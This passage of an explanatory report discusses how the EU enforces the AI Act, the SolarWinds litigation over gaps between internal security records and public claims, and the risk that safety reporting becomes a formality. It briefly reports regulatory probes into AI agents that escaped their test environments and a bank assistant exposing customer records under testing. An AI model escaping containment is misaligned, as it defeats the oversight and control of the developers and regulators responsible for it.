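According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers and can use formal powers when those are not enough. Short of a recall, it can require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Draft procedural rules would also let it order interim measures in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

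So far, the Commission has only asked both companies questions. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the plans as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. It is not yet known whether a resilience report leads to corrective orders under the AI Act.

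The first orders could also fail in court. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude models that escaped during tests. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company could have to report on a model it sells while regulators have little power over a more capable one it is still testing.

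The Commission is also preparing to rely less on companies' accounts. It is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report. If its results differ from a company's Model Report, it will have a much firmer basis for an order than a disagreement about wording.

Companies that build on someone else's model can start this process too. Mondaq points out that they have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about a model provider, and that a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. The bank's main finding would be a poor basis for a complaint, because the leak depended on the bank's own decision to let the assistant open every customer's record. The bank would have a better case if its supplier had failed to provide documentation that the Act requires and the testers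 needed.

### Internal assessments in court

A report can also become evidence years after the decision it was meant to inform. SolarWinds, an American company, sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product, and that thousands of customers had installed those updates.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. A security statement on the company's website described strong password rules and tight control over who could access which systems. But according to the SEC's complaint, staff had recorded serious weaknesses in both in internal documents, and a 2018 presentation by Brown warned that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state".

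In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about the company's disclosures after the attack and its internal accounting controls. He let the fraud claim based on the website statement proceed, because the internal documents made it plausible that the statement had misled investors. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and gave up the right to bring it again. There was no trial, no penalty and no finding that SolarWinds or Brown had committed fraud.

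The case is therefore weak evidence that companies lose in court over such a gap, but it shows how one can lead to a lawsuit. Brown spent two years defending himself against claims that drew partly on his own warnings. Shareholders had also sued the company separately, and it settled for $26 million in 2022.

Shareholders sued the directors, complaining that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because poor reporting between a committee and the full board did not amount to bad faith. The law may therefore give directors less reason to demand good reports than many security staff assume.

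Some companies may conclude that it is safer to write less down. Testers may soften their language, or managers may ask for spoken briefings. This would protect the company from one kind of lawsuit, but it would also make the company less likely to notice and fix the weakness, which would leave customers worse off. It is better to correct the public claim. If the bank promises on its website that the assistant "keeps your details safe from attackers" but the test log shows 22 exposed accounts, the bank should change the website before launch. AI developers could face the same comparison between public claims and internal records under the California and New York bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

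### When reporting becomes a formality

Some critics fear that companies will produce the required documents and carry on as before. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, similarly raises the possibility that the AI Act's duties could remain largely on paper. Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

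The Act's first year supports their concern. Providers had to publish a summary of their training data from August 2025, but could not be fined until a year later. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including that summary (Bertuzzi, 2026). The copyright questions in August went to companies that had still not published a summary or had not answered informal requests. A duty to report evidently has little effect on some companies while nobody enforces it.

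After the Commission gained its powers, the companies it asked about safety answered. The threat of fines and the summer's incidents probably both helped. The incidents had happened just before, and a company with a scandal to explain has reasons beyond fines to cooperate. The copyright questions may offer a cleaner comparison, because the incidents had nothing to do with training data. If the companies asked about copyright now publish their summaries, the most likely explanation is that someone demanded them.

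Regulators also need time to read the answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing one such document from each of the 10 or so most advanced companies would occupy all 40 people for a month. They could do that once or twice a year, but not for every model and every update, so the Office will have to choose which reports to read closely. Companies will have less reason to prepare their reports carefully if the Office only skims them.

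An organisation can find out whether its own reports have become a formality by keeping a short record of what it intended before each report and what it did afterwards:

| Decision | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The date, permissions and safeguards that management proposes | What the board approved, and which finding led to any change |
| Repair | Repairs that staff had already planned | New repairs, their dates and the results of the retest |
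| Supervision | What the bank expects its supervisor to ask | What the supervisor did ask, and what the bank changed in response |
| Public claims | What the website promises about security | Any promise the bank corrected because of the results |

If several reports in a row change nothing, either the system is in good shape or nobody is using the reports. The bank can tell which by checking whether any of those reports contained a result above its limits. An unchanged launch plan is alarming, for example, after a test in which attackers succeeded 15 times as often as the board allows.

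Some of the benefit will not appear in the record. Developers who know that testers will attack the assistant in January may restrict its database access in December, and the report will then contain one fewer serious finding. The test would have made customers safer before anyone wrote the report, but the bank could easily conclude that the test had achieved nothing.
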